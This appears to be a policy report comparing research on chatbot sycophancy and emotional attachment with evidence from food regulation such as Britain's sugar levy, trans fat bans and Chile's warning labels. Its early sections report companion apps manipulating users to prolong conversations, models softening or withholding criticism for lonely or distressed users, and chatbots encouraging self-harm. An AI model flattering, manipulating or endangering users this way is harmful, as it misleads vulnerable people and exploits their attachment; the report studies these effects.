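Kirk and colleagues varied a different trait, how hard a chatbot tries to befriend the user. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a version of Llama every weekday for four weeks. The most relationship-seeking version expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences of its own, while the least relationship-seeking one was cold and formal.

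In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions about 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to four points. But people who used these versions were about six points sadder when conversations ended, and more interested in having an AI companion in future. This decline in liking alongside growing attachment resembles the claim in the food addiction debate that people can crave foods they don't especially enjoy.

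Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person came to want the AI more while liking it less. For people who also discussed emotional topics, the estimate was one in 11. But "wanting" here means sadness when conversations ended, which rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so it might be ordinary sadness at a goodbye.

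Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on emotional health, loneliness or social connection after four weeks. It improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this benefit faded. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed British politics. Their emotional health was no worse than that of a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, so they may have missed a benefit rather than been harmed.

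In a smaller trial summarized in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice.

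On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain both changes. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could choose their topics, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

People who used the expressive voice were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time. However, they spent about 6.2 minutes a day with it, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. Because the comparison adjusts for time, and the voice itself may have made people talk longer, it could miss some harm.

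A later analysis of the same trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), found that the conversations had changed whom people wanted to confide in. The share who would choose AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). The preference for AI rose by 11.6 points among people assigned personal topics and 9.5 points among those with a free choice, but not among those assigned non-personal topics. Since people didn't choose their group, this is good evidence that the conversations caused the shift. But these were stated preferences, and nobody tracked whom people actually turned to.

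Confiding in an AI isn't necessarily bad for people. In two of the team's other experiments, people who wanted to talk to an AI enjoyed the conversation more if they got one than if they got a human stranger. De Freitas and colleagues also cite their earlier work, in which AI companions made people less lonely by making them feel heard.

### Taking assistants away

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. They used a browser extension to block 36 AI sites.

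Loneliness fell more in the two-week group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and that group also saw more people in person. Two weeks after they could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Their mood, general well-being and time spent working didn't detectably change.

This is the best causal evidence that a general assistant can make people lonelier, but flattery is probably not the main reason. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only about 3% of conversation topics were relationships or personal reflection. Some people said that without AI, they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. A perfectly candid assistant would replace those conversations too. The loneliness looks like an effect of the amount of use rather than the harm per unit, so better answers wouldn't remove it.

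The result could still be somewhat inaccurate. Participants knew whether they had given up AI for one day or two weeks, and 86% of the two-week group finished the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. All participants had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the sample probably excluded the people most attached to it.

### Who is most affected

The trials only partly support the idea that lonely people suffer most. In the three-week flattery study, the main effects were no larger for people with weaker social ties or for people who already trusted AI advice more. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI helped people who used it for hours a day no more than it helped lighter users, but it reduced loneliness more in people with older accounts.

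Fang and colleagues found that people with a stronger tendency to get attached to others ended the month lonelier, and that those who had used companion apps before ended it more dependent on the chatbot. These were exploratory analyses of many traits, so some of the results may be due to chance.

Vulnerable people might also get worse answers. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, August 2026) tested seven models on 200 Reddit posts about personal conflicts and about 400 posts of unpopular opinions. Each model first evaluated a post as a stranger's account, then received the same post as a message from the user. When a model had judged the stranger to be in the wrong, it left that criticism out of its reply to the user in 28% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and up to 46% for Llama 3.3.

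Part of that gap may come from the prompts, because the researchers asked the models to evaluate the stranger but sent the user's post with no question. Their next comparison avoids this problem by keeping the user's post the same and adding that the user had recently been feeling sad, lonely, happy or in some other state. Most models then held back more criticism, especially from lonely or distressed users. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, sycophancy on the conflict posts rose by 17 to 25 percentage points.

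The models often avoided giving a verdict and did not openly take the user's side. When someone is in acute distress, it may be kind to delay criticism. It would be harder to defend an assistant that stored a note that the user was lonely and then went easy on them for months.

These findings could all be true. A lonely person may react to one flattering answer much as anyone else would, but may also have more of these conversations, get softer answers and have fewer friends to offer a second opinion. Trials that assign everyone the same five or ten minutes of use a day would miss most of the difference between lonely users and others.

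### Lonely users, rare cases and short trials

Fang and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This doesn't prove that heavy use does harm, because participants chose how long to chat. The analysis adjusts for how lonely they were at the start, but that only partly solves the problem. Someone whose partner moved out in the second week might become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, even if the chatbot did them no harm.

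The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and followed up about a year later, when only 439 of them responded. It links sustained companionship use to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. The study uses a statistical correction for dropout, but no correction can fully make up for losing almost two-thirds of the sample or for the lack of random assignment.

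Small average effects are also little evidence against rare, severe harm. Suppose one user in 10,000 came to serious harm because of a chatbot. A trial of 1,000 people would include no such case about 90% of the time, yet among 500 million users there would be 50,000. This rate is invented, but the trials couldn't rule it out, because even with no serious cases among 1,000 people, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 1,000. Kirk and colleagues also monitored their participants' welfare throughout, which commercial apps may not do.

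Individual deaths are limited evidence of a chatbot's effect because investigators can read what it told the person but can't observe what that person would have done without it. They can still learn from the logs that the chatbot encouraged self-harm, which is a serious failure whether or not it changed the outcome.

The average effects could grow or shrink over time. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week study, attachment grew while enjoyment declined, and people might eventually get bored and leave. In the three-week flattery study, people felt increasingly understood by the AI, but the study was too short to show whether this would level off.

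### Companion apps compared with general assistants

There is strong evidence that companion apps manipulate people to prolong conversations. Researchers observed the behavior in five popular apps and showed in experiments that it works. De Freitas and colleagues did not audit ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so their 37% figure is not evidence about those assistants. The evidence that companion apps reduce long-term welfare is weaker. It consists mainly of surveys, whose results may reflect lonely people seeking out the apps, and a few severe cases.

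There is moderate evidence that general assistants cause slight social harm. One randomized experiment found that people were a little less lonely without them, though flattery probably had little to do with it. Another found that flattery made people slightly less satisfied with their social lives, but it used a version of GPT-4o instructed to flatter. None of these trials compared an ordinary commercial assistant with a slightly more candid version of itself over several weeks, the comparison that matters most to the argument about flattery. There is no good evidence yet that flattery from general assistants seriously harms the average user.

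People also use general assistants as companions. A third of the participants Kirk and colleagues surveyed had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and most of that third had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Rules that cover only products sold as companions may do little to protect these users.

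## What taxes, bans and reformulation targets did to food

Governments have much more experience regulating popular foods than AI assistants. They have taxed ingredients, set voluntary targets for firms and banned some ingredients. All three policies can lead to reformulation, or changes to the recipes of existing products. Judged by how much recipes changed and how much this changed people's consumption, bans on industrial trans fat worked best. A British levy on sugary drinks changed recipes a lot, but the size of its effect on consumption is disputed. A voluntary British program to reduce sugar in food fell far short of its goal.

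### How the British levy rewarded new recipes

The UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy charges manufacturers and importers according to how much sugar their drinks contain. The government announced it in March 2016 and began charging it in April 2018, at these rates:

| Sugar per 100 ml | Levy per liter |
|---|---|
| Less than 5 g | None |
| 5 g to just under 8 g | 18p |
| 8 g or more | 24p |

Pure fruit juice, milk-based drinks and small producers were exempt.

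Most taxes on sugary drinks work by raising prices so that people buy less. A flat tax per liter gives firms no reason to use less sugar, because the tax stays the same. Under the British levy, a firm pays nothing on a drink with less than 5 grams of sugar per 100 milliliters. Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, went from 10.3 grams to 4.7. At 10.3 grams, the levy on a two-liter bottle would be 48p. Cutting the sugar to 8.1 grams would save nothing and cutting it to 7.9 would save 12p, but at 4.7 grams the levy is zero.

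The two years' notice gave firms time to change their recipes and avoid paying the levy, and many did. In its first year the levy raised £240 million, less than half of the £520 million forecast, according to the UK government's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025).

### What happened to recipes and prices

*Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues, 2020) tracked the drinks on supermarket websites from September 2015 to February 2019. It used an interrupted time series, which compares what happened after a policy with a projection of the earlier trend. Before the announcement, 51.7% of the drinks that the levy could cover contained more than 5 grams of sugar. By February 2019 only 15.4% did, which was 33.8 percentage points below the projection. More than half of that gap had opened by 50 days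 before the levy began.

The team also tracked exempt juices and milk drinks, which the levy should not have affected. The share of these above 5 grams fell 7.9 points below its own trend. Scarborough and colleagues saw little evidence of an effect on these drinks, but the fall suggests that part of the 33.8 points came from a wider move away from sugar. Subtracting the full 7.9 points would still leave about 26. The team had only about six months of data from before the announcement, a short period for estimating a trend.

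A comparison between countries supports the conclusion that the British levy changed what was on sale. *The impact of tiered soft drink taxes in Europe* (Leibinger, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) compared four countries with tiered taxes to a weighted mix of eight with no soft drink tax. By 2022, the average British soft drink had 1.7 grams less sugar per 100 milliliters than the comparison predicted. The study found no clear effect in France, Portugal or Ireland.

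Those countries charged lower rates, and France used many small steps, which gave firms less reason to make one big cut in sugar. France also taxed artificially sweetened drinks. In Ireland, firms may have changed their recipes before the period the study counted as "after". Britain was also running a public campaign against sugar and a voluntary program for food at the time, so Leibinger and colleagues can't attribute the whole British effect to the levy.

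Firms that cut sugar aimed for the levy's 5-gram threshold and usually went no further. Scarborough and colleagues found a cluster of drinks with between 4.5 and 5 grams of sugar after the levy began. *The impact of the UK soft drink industry levy* (Luick, Bandy and colleagues, 2024) followed 87 drinks at Tesco, Britain's largest supermarket, that started in the top tier. By March 2020, 39 had dropped below 5 grams and only 13 had moved to the middle tier. The other 35 stayed in the top tier because their makers preferred to pay the levy.

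The effect on prices is much less clear. Scarborough and colleagues found that the price of top-tier drinks rose by 7.5p a liter, about a third of the levy, while middle-tier drinks got cheaper. Luick and colleagues found that the price of top-tier drinks at Tesco rose by 49p a liter, twice the levy. Neither study weighted drinks by sales volume, so expensive drinks that sold little could have had a large effect on the averages.

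### How much less sugar people bought and consumed

The sugar in shop-bought soft drinks in Britain fell by almost half. The British government attributes this to the levy, but the levy was not the only cause. Bandy, Scarborough and colleagues (2020), in *Reductions in sugar sales from soft drinks in the UK from 2015 to 2018*, found that the sugar sold in soft drinks fell by 30% per person in three years, even though people bought 5% more liters. They warned that their study did not measure the levy's own effect, because sugar was already falling and they had only four yearly data points.

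*Changes in soft drinks purchased by British households* (Rogers, Pell and colleagues, 2023), a study of about 22,000 households, found a much smaller effect after accounting for the earlier trend. It estimated that a year after the levy began, the average household was buying 8 grams less sugar a week in soft drinks than the trend predicted, a reduction of 2.7%, or less than a teaspoon per person. The paper replaced a version that the team had retracted after finding that they had inverted a statistical weight.

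The 2.7% figure understates the levy's effect because the total includes milk, juice and powdered drinks, which the levy didn't cover and which supplied about two-thirds of the sugar before the announcement. Among the drinks it could cover, weekly sugar purchases fell by 16.2 grams in the top tier and 11.5 grams in the middle tier, but rose by 19.2 grams in untaxed drinks, largely because reformulated drinks had moved into that group. The net fall of 8.5 grams is roughly a seventh of the sugar that households would otherwise have bought in these drinks.

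The estimate also depends heavily on what would have happened without the levy. Purchases of the sweetest drinks were already falling steeply, and the study assumed they would have kept falling at the same rate. For middle-tier drinks, the projection fell below zero, which is impossible. If the earlier decline would have slowed without the levy, the levy had a larger effect than estimated.

The change also varied widely between households. Rogers, Cummins and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in household purchasing of soft drinks*, found that 19 months after the levy began, sugar bought in soft drinks was 14% below trend in low-income households and 3.4% above trend in high-income ones. It was also about 14% below trend in households with children. Low-income households and those with children had bought the most sugar in drinks before the levy, so it may have helped them most.

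Food diaries suggest a bigger change. *Estimated changes in free sugar consumption* (Rogers, Cummins and colleagues, 2024) used a national survey of what people ate and drank. Free sugar is mainly sugar added to food, plus the sugar in juice, honey and syrups.

| Free sugar per day, compared with the earlier trend | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| From soft drinks | −3.0 g | −5.2 g |
| From all food and drink | −4.8 g | −10.9 g |

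The household study's figure equals only about half a gram per person per day. Drinks bought outside the home could explain some of the gap, since the diaries included them and the household data did not. But more than half of the fall in adults' sugar intake came from food, which the levy didn't cover. Publicity about sugar may have changed what people ate, or made them less willing to record sugary food. The share of energy people got from sugar did not clearly change compared with the trend. The levy probably reduced sugar intake, but the diaries can't show that it caused the whole fall.

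A new recipe may also last longer than a change in buying habits. At Tesco, the sugar reductions held until at least March 2020. Poland began taxing sugary drinks in 2021. *Sugar tax in Poland* reports that the share of adults who drank them daily fell from 10.1% in 2018 to 4.4% in 2022, then rose to 8.5% by 2025. These are simple survey trends that span the pandemic, so they are weak evidence about the tax. But people who lose interest in a health campaign can easily go back to an old drink unless its recipe has changed.

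### Teeth, obesity and an unexpected result

The most believable health benefit is less tooth decay, because sugar causes decay directly. Rogers, Conway and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated impact of the UK soft drinks industry levy on childhood hospital admissions*, studied children admitted to English hospitals to have decayed teeth removed. Watt (2024), in *What is the impact of the UK soft drinks industry levy on childhood tooth decay?*, reports that admissions were 12.1% lower than expected from the earlier trend. The reduction was 28.6% for children under five and 5.5% for those aged five to nine.

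The evidence on obesity is mixed. Rogers, Cummins and colleagues (2023), in *Associations between trajectories of obesity prevalence in English primary school children*, used measurements of about a million schoolchildren a year. Nineteen months after the levy began, obesity among girls aged 10 and 11 was 1.6 percentage points lower than the earlier trend predicted. It had still risen slightly, from an average of 17.3% before the levy was announced to 17.9% afterwards. The study found no overall change among boys of that age or among children aged four and five. Boys drink more sugary drinks than girls, so if the levy had caused the girls' result, boys should probably have benefited too.

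*The UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy and childhood hospital admissions for asthma* reports that asthma admissions fell 20.9% below trend. Some earlier research had linked sugary drinks to asthma symptoms, so a benefit is possible. But it would be surprising if a modest cut in sugar reduced asthma admissions more than it reduced tooth extractions. With this method, it is easy to attribute a change to a policy when it had another cause. That may have happened here, and it could also have happened in the findings on obesity and teeth.

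### A lower threshold from 2028

In November 2025, the British government decided to lower the threshold from 5 grams to 4.5 and end the exemptions for milk-based drinks and milk substitutes with added sugar. Both changes take effect on January 1, 2028, which again gives firms about two years to prepare.

The government had proposed a threshold of 4 grams from April 2027. Producers objected that many drinks already had as little sugar as was technically possible, and one said it could not get from 5 grams to 4 in a way customers would accept. Such warnings deserve some skepticism, since after 2016 firms cut much more sugar than the government had expected. A drink with 4.9 grams needs to lose only about a tenth of its sugar to reach 4.4. The government estimates that drinks with 4.5 to 4.9 grams make up 11% of soft drink sales, and assumes that firms will reformulate 65% of the sales newly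 covered by the levy.

### Voluntary targets for sugar and salt

In 2016, the British government asked food companies to cut sugar by 20% by 2020 in the foods that contributed most to children's intake, such as biscuits, cereals and chocolate. Companies faced no penalty for missing the target. The UK government's *Sugar reduction* (2022) reports the final results.

| Product sold in shops | Change in average sugar content, 2015–2020 |
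|---|---|
| All foods in the program | −3.5% |
| Breakfast cereals | −14.9% |
| Yogurts | −13.5% |
| Biscuits | −3.1% |
| Chocolate | −0.9% |
| Drinks covered by the levy | −46% |

Restaurants, cafés and takeaways cut the sugar content of their food by only 0.2% from 2017 to 2020. The total amount of sugar sold in the program's foods rose by 7.1%, because people bought more of these foods. Some of that increase came from the early months of the pandemic, when people ate more at home. Part of the apparent improvement in recipes also came from changes in what people bought. Sugar in sweet spreads fell by 10.1%, largely because people bought more peanut butter, which has less sugar than jam or chocolate spread.

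Sugar fell far more under the levy (46%) than under the voluntary target (3.5%), but neither figure is adjusted for earlier trends, and sugar is easier to replace in drinks than in biscuits or chocolate. In those foods it also provides bulk and texture, so a firm can't just replace it with a few drops of sweetener. The comparison is good evidence that the voluntary program failed to reach its goal, but weaker evidence of what a tax on biscuits would have achieved.

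Drink sales can also move away from sugar without a tax. *Evolving Sweet Preferences* traces a shift toward drinks without added sugar in Australia from 1997 to 2024. The shift seemed to speed up around 2015, and the study links this acceleration to a voluntary industry pledge. Since the shift had begun long before the pledge, the sales figures alone can't show how much the pledge contributed.

Britain's earlier salt program did better, at least at first. The government's Food Standards Agency set targets for dozens of types of food in 2006 and later tightened them. Scarborough and colleagues cite a study in which salt in commonly eaten foods fell by 7% between 2006 and 2011. Adults' average intake, measured from urine samples, fell from about 9.5 grams a day in 2000–01 to 8.1 in 2011. People adding less salt at the table may also have contributed to this drop.

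Progress slowed after 2011, when the government moved salt into the Public Health Responsibility Deal, under which companies made their own pledges. Anthony Laverty and colleagues estimated in 2019 that men's salt intake fell by 0.20 grams a day each year before the deal and by 0.11 afterwards. A survey in England in 2018–19 found an average intake of 8.4 grams a day, above the official limit of 6. The slowdown fits the idea that voluntary targets work better when a regulator keeps checking and tightening them. The timing doesn't prove that weaker oversight caused it, though, because companies may have made the easiest cuts first.

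### Why firms hesitate to move first

A firm that cuts sugar or salt when its rival doesn't risks losing customers who prefer the old recipe. The table uses invented numbers to show how this risk can stop two firms from making a change that would cost each of them very little if both made it. It gives one firm's yearly profit, and its rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival keeps its recipe | Rival cuts sugar |
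|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its recipe | £100 million | £108 million |
| Firm cuts sugar | £90 million | £98 million |

Each firm earns £10 million more by keeping its recipe, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore keep their recipes, even though they would lose only £2 million each if they both cut sugar. A voluntary target doesn't change these numbers unless customers or the press punish firms that miss it.

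Suppose that a firm must pay a £12 million levy if it keeps its recipe. Its profit from keeping it falls to £88 million or £96 million, depending on what the other firm does, so cutting sugar earns it £2 million more in either case. Once both firms have cut sugar, they earn £98 million each and pay no levy. A levy of £8 million would fail, because keeping the recipe would still earn £2 million more. This may be one reason lower taxes in other countries had less effect. A ban removes the choice to keep the old recipe.

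The real British market fits this account fairly well. Sales of drinks covered by the levy rose by 21% between 2015 and 2020, and the household study cites research that found no lasting damage to soft drink companies' turnover or share value. A company that made the same cuts alone might have done much worse.

How much a firm loses by going first depends on how much customers notice. If the new recipe tastes nearly the same, the firm may lose almost no customers. Small cuts across a whole industry also give people time to get used to less salt or sugar, whereas a sudden cut by one brand is easy to notice and avoid. This is why the salt program lowered its targets in stages.

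### Bans on industrial trans fat

Manufacturers made most trans fat by adding hydrogen to vegetable oil. This turned a cheap liquid oil into a more solid fat that kept well and gave pastry and margarine a good texture. Trans fat raises LDL cholesterol, which clogs arteries, and lowers HDL cholesterol, which is linked to a lower risk of heart disease. By the 1990s, large studies had also linked trans fat to heart disease.

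Denmark became the first country to restrict industrial trans fat by law. Rules that took effect in 2003 and 2004 limited it to 2% of the fat in any food, and it almost disappeared from Danish products within a few years. Danish margarine makers had already removed most of theirs in the 1990s, so the law mainly affected other foods, such as fries, pastries and microwave popcorn. These foods mattered because someone who ate a lot of them could get a harmful dose even when the national average was low.

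In 2016, the economists Brandon Restrepo and Matthias Rieger compared deaths from cardiovascular disease in Denmark with those in a weighted mix of other wealthy countries. In the three years after Denmark's trans fat law, the country had about 14 fewer cardiovascular deaths a year per 100,000 people than the comparison predicted. That is a large effect for a law that removed only the last of the trans fat in Danish food, so other improvements in Danish health may explain some of it.

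In the United States, cities and counties restricted trans fat before the federal government did. New York City restricted it in restaurants in 2007 and 2008. Sonia Angell and colleagues collected receipts from customers at fast-food chains and found that the trans fat in the average purchase fell from 2.9 grams to 0.5. Saturated fat rose by about 0.55 grams, so restaurants replaced only a small part of the trans fat with another unhealthy fat. Customers did not have to change their orders to benefit.

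Several other counties in New York State adopted similar rules. In 2017, Eric Brandt and colleagues reported that three or more years after the restrictions began, hospital admissions for heart attack and stroke had fallen 6.2% further in these counties than in counties without restrictions. The effect was clear for heart attacks but not for strokes alone. The counties with restrictions were more urban and may have differed in other ways that the study could not fully adjust for. Still, this evidence is stronger than most of the health evidence on the British levy because it compares neighboring counties under different rules during the same years.

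In 2015 the federal government decided that partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of industrial trans fat, were no longer generally recognized as safe, and it gave most manufacturers until 2018 to stop using them. Americans were eating much less trans fat well before 2015. Government scientists found that levels in white adults' blood fell by 58% between 2000 and 2009, a period that included new labeling rules, local bans and voluntary changes. The federal ban therefore didn't cause most of the decline, but it stopped firms from going back to these oils and covered those still using them.

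Other countries followed with similar laws. By the end of 2023, according to the World Health Organization, 53 countries had policies that met its standard, covering 46% of the world's population.

Trans fat was easier to remove than sugar because firms could replace it with palm oil, blended fats and new varieties of sunflower and soybean oil, which customers liked about as much. A few products needed a lot of work, but most customers probably never noticed the change. Sugar is harder to replace in soda because people buy soda for its sweetness.

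### Sweeteners and other side effects

Soft drink makers mostly kept their drinks sweet but replaced some of the sugar. At Tesco, the share of levy-eligible drinks with non-sugar sweeteners rose from about 73% before the levy began to 80% afterwards. The data show only whether a drink contained a sweetener, not how much, and many firms had already changed their recipes before the study started, so people's total sweetener intake could have risen more than these figures indicate.

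This replacement made the levy easier for customers to accept, but it did little to reduce their taste for sweet drinks. In the household study, total purchases of soft drinks rose by 2.6% compared with the trend. The World Health Organization advises against using non-sugar sweeteners to control weight or prevent disease, because it found no clear long-term benefit and some signs of risk. Those risks are uncertain, because people who are already unwell or gaining weight may be more likely to choose diet drinks. Swapping 10 grams of sugar for a sweetener is probably still good for people's teeth.

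People could also have replaced sugary drinks with other treats. The household study found no clear increase in purchases of sweets and chocolate, but it could easily have missed one. Its best estimate was a rise of 18 grams a week in sugar from these products, with an uncertainty range from a fall of 16 grams to a rise of 52. A rise of 18 grams would be more than twice the 8 grams saved on drinks. The food diaries are more reassuring, since they covered the whole diet and total sugar intake fell.

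Some firms changed the package size as well as the recipe. Drinks in the top levy tier at Tesco shrank by about 300 milliliters on average when the levy began, counting a multipack as one product. There were weak signs that they were growing again by 2020. Smaller packages might help people drink less, or they might just hide a price rise.

### When reformulation worked

Firms reformulated most where they could remove a harmful ingredient and keep what customers liked. Replacement oils let them do this with trans fat, and sweeteners worked fairly well in soda. Chocolate has no equally good substitute for sugar, and its recipe barely changed. A regulator that ignores this difference may set the same target for every product and get results only from those that are easiest to reformulate.

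It also helped if rivals faced the same rule at the same time. But firms did not always have to be compelled. Bottled milk drinks were exempt from the levy, yet their average added sugar fell by 29.7% between 2017 and 2020, beating a voluntary target of 20%. The government had suggested in 2018 that it might extend the levy to these drinks, so firms may have acted to avoid a tax. Or the industry may have already learned from the levy how to use less sugar. A voluntary target seems more likely to work when firms believe that missing it will lead to something worse.

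Sugar and trans fat were also easier to regulate because laboratories could measure them, so firms knew exactly how much to remove and regulators could check. It is much less clear whether anyone could set a similar threshold for sycophancy. Even with a good measure, the choice of threshold matters a great deal. The 5-gram threshold gave firms a strong reason to cut sugar to 4.9 grams but no further reason to cut it to 3. Regulators can address this by lowering the threshold in stages, as Britain did with salt and now plans to do with sugar, as long as they give firms enough notice to develop new recipes.

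## What labels, advertising limits and lawsuits did to food

Chile also set thresholds for sugar and salt and tightened them in stages, but it required black warning labels on foods that exceeded them instead of taxing those foods. Many firms changed their recipes within a year. It is too early to tell whether Britain's advertising limits have changed what people eat. Recent lawsuits against makers of ultra-processed food have not yet forced any changes.

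### Chile's black labels

Chile passed its food labeling and advertising law in 2012 and began enforcing it in June 2016. A packaged food with added sugar, sodium or saturated fat must carry a black octagon for each limit it exceeds, up to a maximum of four. Companies can't market labeled products to children, and schools can't sell them. The limits for solid food became much stricter over three years:

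| Limit per 100 g | From 2016 | From 2018 | From 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories | 350 | 300 | 275 |
| Sugars | 22.5 g | 15 g | 10 g |
| Saturated fat | 6 g | 5 g | 4 g |
| Sodium | 800 mg | 500 mg | 400 mg |

*The Food Supply Prior to the Implementation of the Chilean Law*, a study of 6,861 products, concluded that most packaged products would carry at least one label unless firms changed them.

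Rebolledo, Ferrer-Rosende and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in the critical nutrient content of packaged foods and beverages*, tracked best-selling products in Santiago and judged them all by the final limits in Chile's law. The share that exceeded at least one limit fell from 70.8% before the law to 52.5% in early 2020. Among liquids it fell by about half, from 51.9% to 26.1%. The share of products over the sugar limit fell by 44 percentage points for sweet spreads and 40 for breakfast cereals, but by only 4.5 for candy, which could be chance. The study had no comparison country, so some of these declines might have happened without the law.

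Firms did not make solid food less calorie-dense. About 46% of solid products exceeded the calorie limit before the law and 47% did afterwards. Calorie density seemed to be the main cause of overeating in Kevin Hall's second trial, so the law may have had the least effect on the property of food that matters most for weight.

### How labels work on people who don't read them

A label can change diets by leading shoppers to buy something else or by leading the manufacturer to change the recipe to avoid it. A recipe change also affects people who never look at labels. In Chile, a firm that got a cereal under every limit avoided the label and could also keep its cartoon mascot and sell the cereal in schools. Because the label, advertising and school rules started together, nobody can say how much the label would have achieved alone.

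In *Decreases in purchases of energy, sodium, sugar, and saturated fat*, Taillie, Bercholz and colleagues (2024) followed the purchases of 2,844 households. In the year from July 2018, the households bought 36.8% less sugar, 23.0% fewer calories, 21.9% less sodium and 15.7% less saturated fat from products above the final limits than expected from the earlier trend. The pattern was similar in richer and poorer households.

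These figures exaggerate how much diets improved, because they stop counting a product once its recipe meets the limits. Suppose a family buys a kilogram of yogurt a week, and the maker cuts its sugar from 12 grams per 100 grams to 9, which is within the limit. The family's weekly sugar from products above the limits falls by 120 grams, but the yogurt still contains 90 grams, so the family buys only 30 grams less sugar.

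Total purchases are a better guide. After the law's first phase, people bought 10% less sugar and 4% fewer calories overall, according to *The Impact of Mandatory Food-Marketing Regulations on Purchase and Exposure*. Such estimates are uncertain, and some of Taillie and colleagues' results changed when they calculated the pre-law trend from a shorter period.

Fretes, Corvalán and colleagues (2023), in *Changes in children's and adolescents' dietary intake*, found that sugar's share of the calories children consumed at school, where the sales ban applied, fell by 4.5 percentage points by 2018 and 11.8 by 2019.

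There is little evidence yet on the law's health effects. *Changes in Children's Adherence to Sustainable Healthy Diets* notes that childhood obesity fell from 24.6% in 2016 to 23.3% in 2023. This simple before-and-after comparison spans the pandemic, so it can't show whether the law caused the decline.

### Advertising limits in Chile and Britain

Chile first restricted advertising aimed at children. Preschoolers' exposure to advertisements for products above the limits fell by 44%, and adolescents' by 58%. But children also watch programs made for adults, so in 2018 Chile banned all television advertising of these products from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. Taillie and colleagues cite a study that found 63% fewer such advertisements on television in this second phase. Another study's title states its conclusion: *Restricting child-directed ads is effective, but adding a time-based ban is better*.

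Britain's advertising restrictions took effect on January 5, 2026. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons (2026), companies can't advertise an identifiable "less healthy" product on television between 5:30 a.m. and 9 p.m., or in paid online space at any time. The rules cover 13 categories of food high in fat, salt or sugar, such as confectionery and crisps. They exempt smaller businesses, billboards, and companies' own websites and apps. They also exempt advertisements that show a brand but no identifiable product, so a chocolate company can still advertise its name during a family program.

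The government expects the restrictions to remove up to 7.2 billion calories a year from children's diets and to reduce the number of children with obesity by about 20,000, according to New Food's *UK junk food advertising ban comes into force*. The calorie reduction would average about 1.4 calories a day for each of roughly 14 million British children, though it could be much larger for those who see the most advertising.

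Even this may be optimistic. *Mind the gaps*, a report by the research foundation Nesta, estimates that the rules affect 8% of spending on food and drink advertising, and that this could fall to about 1% as companies switch to billboards and brand advertising. Closing the main loopholes could raise the share to 33%. Nesta wants stricter rules, and its 1% figure is a forecast of how companies will react.

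The earliest data on how companies reacted fit that forecast fairly well. Ebiquity's *LHF advertising after the watershed*, which covers three months, reports that companies with strong brands and a flexible range of products were finding ways to keep reaching their audience, while others were reconsidering television altogether. Ebiquity, a media consultancy, measured how companies advertised and did not measure what children ate.

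The loopholes partly result from eight years of negotiation. The government first proposed the restrictions in 2018, then delayed them four times and held eight consultations. In 2021, after feedback from industry, it dropped its plan to cover companies' own websites and marketing emails. In 2025, under further pressure, it wrote the exemption for brands into law.

### Partnership and personal responsibility

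Food companies oppose rules, but they also offer to help solve the problems those rules address, a strategy that researchers quoted by Lencucha (2022), in *Situating Food Industry Influence*, call "appeasement, co-option and partnership". Companies join government programs and promise healthier recipes, while arguing that people are responsible for what they eat. Lencucha thinks governments accept this because they want growth and jobs, and PepsiCo alone employed almost 300,000 people.

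Defenders of partnerships point out that companies have the skills, supply chains and reach to change what millions of people eat. The Consumer Brands Association, a trade group, says manufacturers are already introducing healthier choices, according to the Washington Examiner's *San Francisco sues companies over 'ultra-processed' foods*.

Critics reply that partnerships rarely achieve their aims. Knai, Chavez-Ugalde and colleagues (2025), in *A critical interrogation of the legitimacy of commercial actors*, cite a 2024 review that found little if any benefit. They also cite a modeling study which estimated that England's Public Health Responsibility Deal, the voluntary program that took over the salt targets, made health worse because it lacked proper targets, monitoring and enforcement. Their own study is weaker evidence because they interviewed 16 academics and nobody from industry. One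 of the 16 suggested that companies should help carry out food policy but not help write it. That seems sensible because it would use the companies' expertise without letting them choose how strict the rules are.

The appeal to personal responsibility has some force, since nobody makes an adult buy a chocolate bar. It is much less convincing for children.

### The Philadelphia lawsuit

Bryce Martinez learned at 16 that he had type 2 diabetes and fatty liver disease. In December 2024 he sued 11 companies, including Kraft Heinz, Coca-Cola and Nestlé, in a Philadelphia court. He alleged that they had designed ultra-processed foods to be addictive, marketed them to children and concealed the risks. Kraft Heinz moved the case to federal court.

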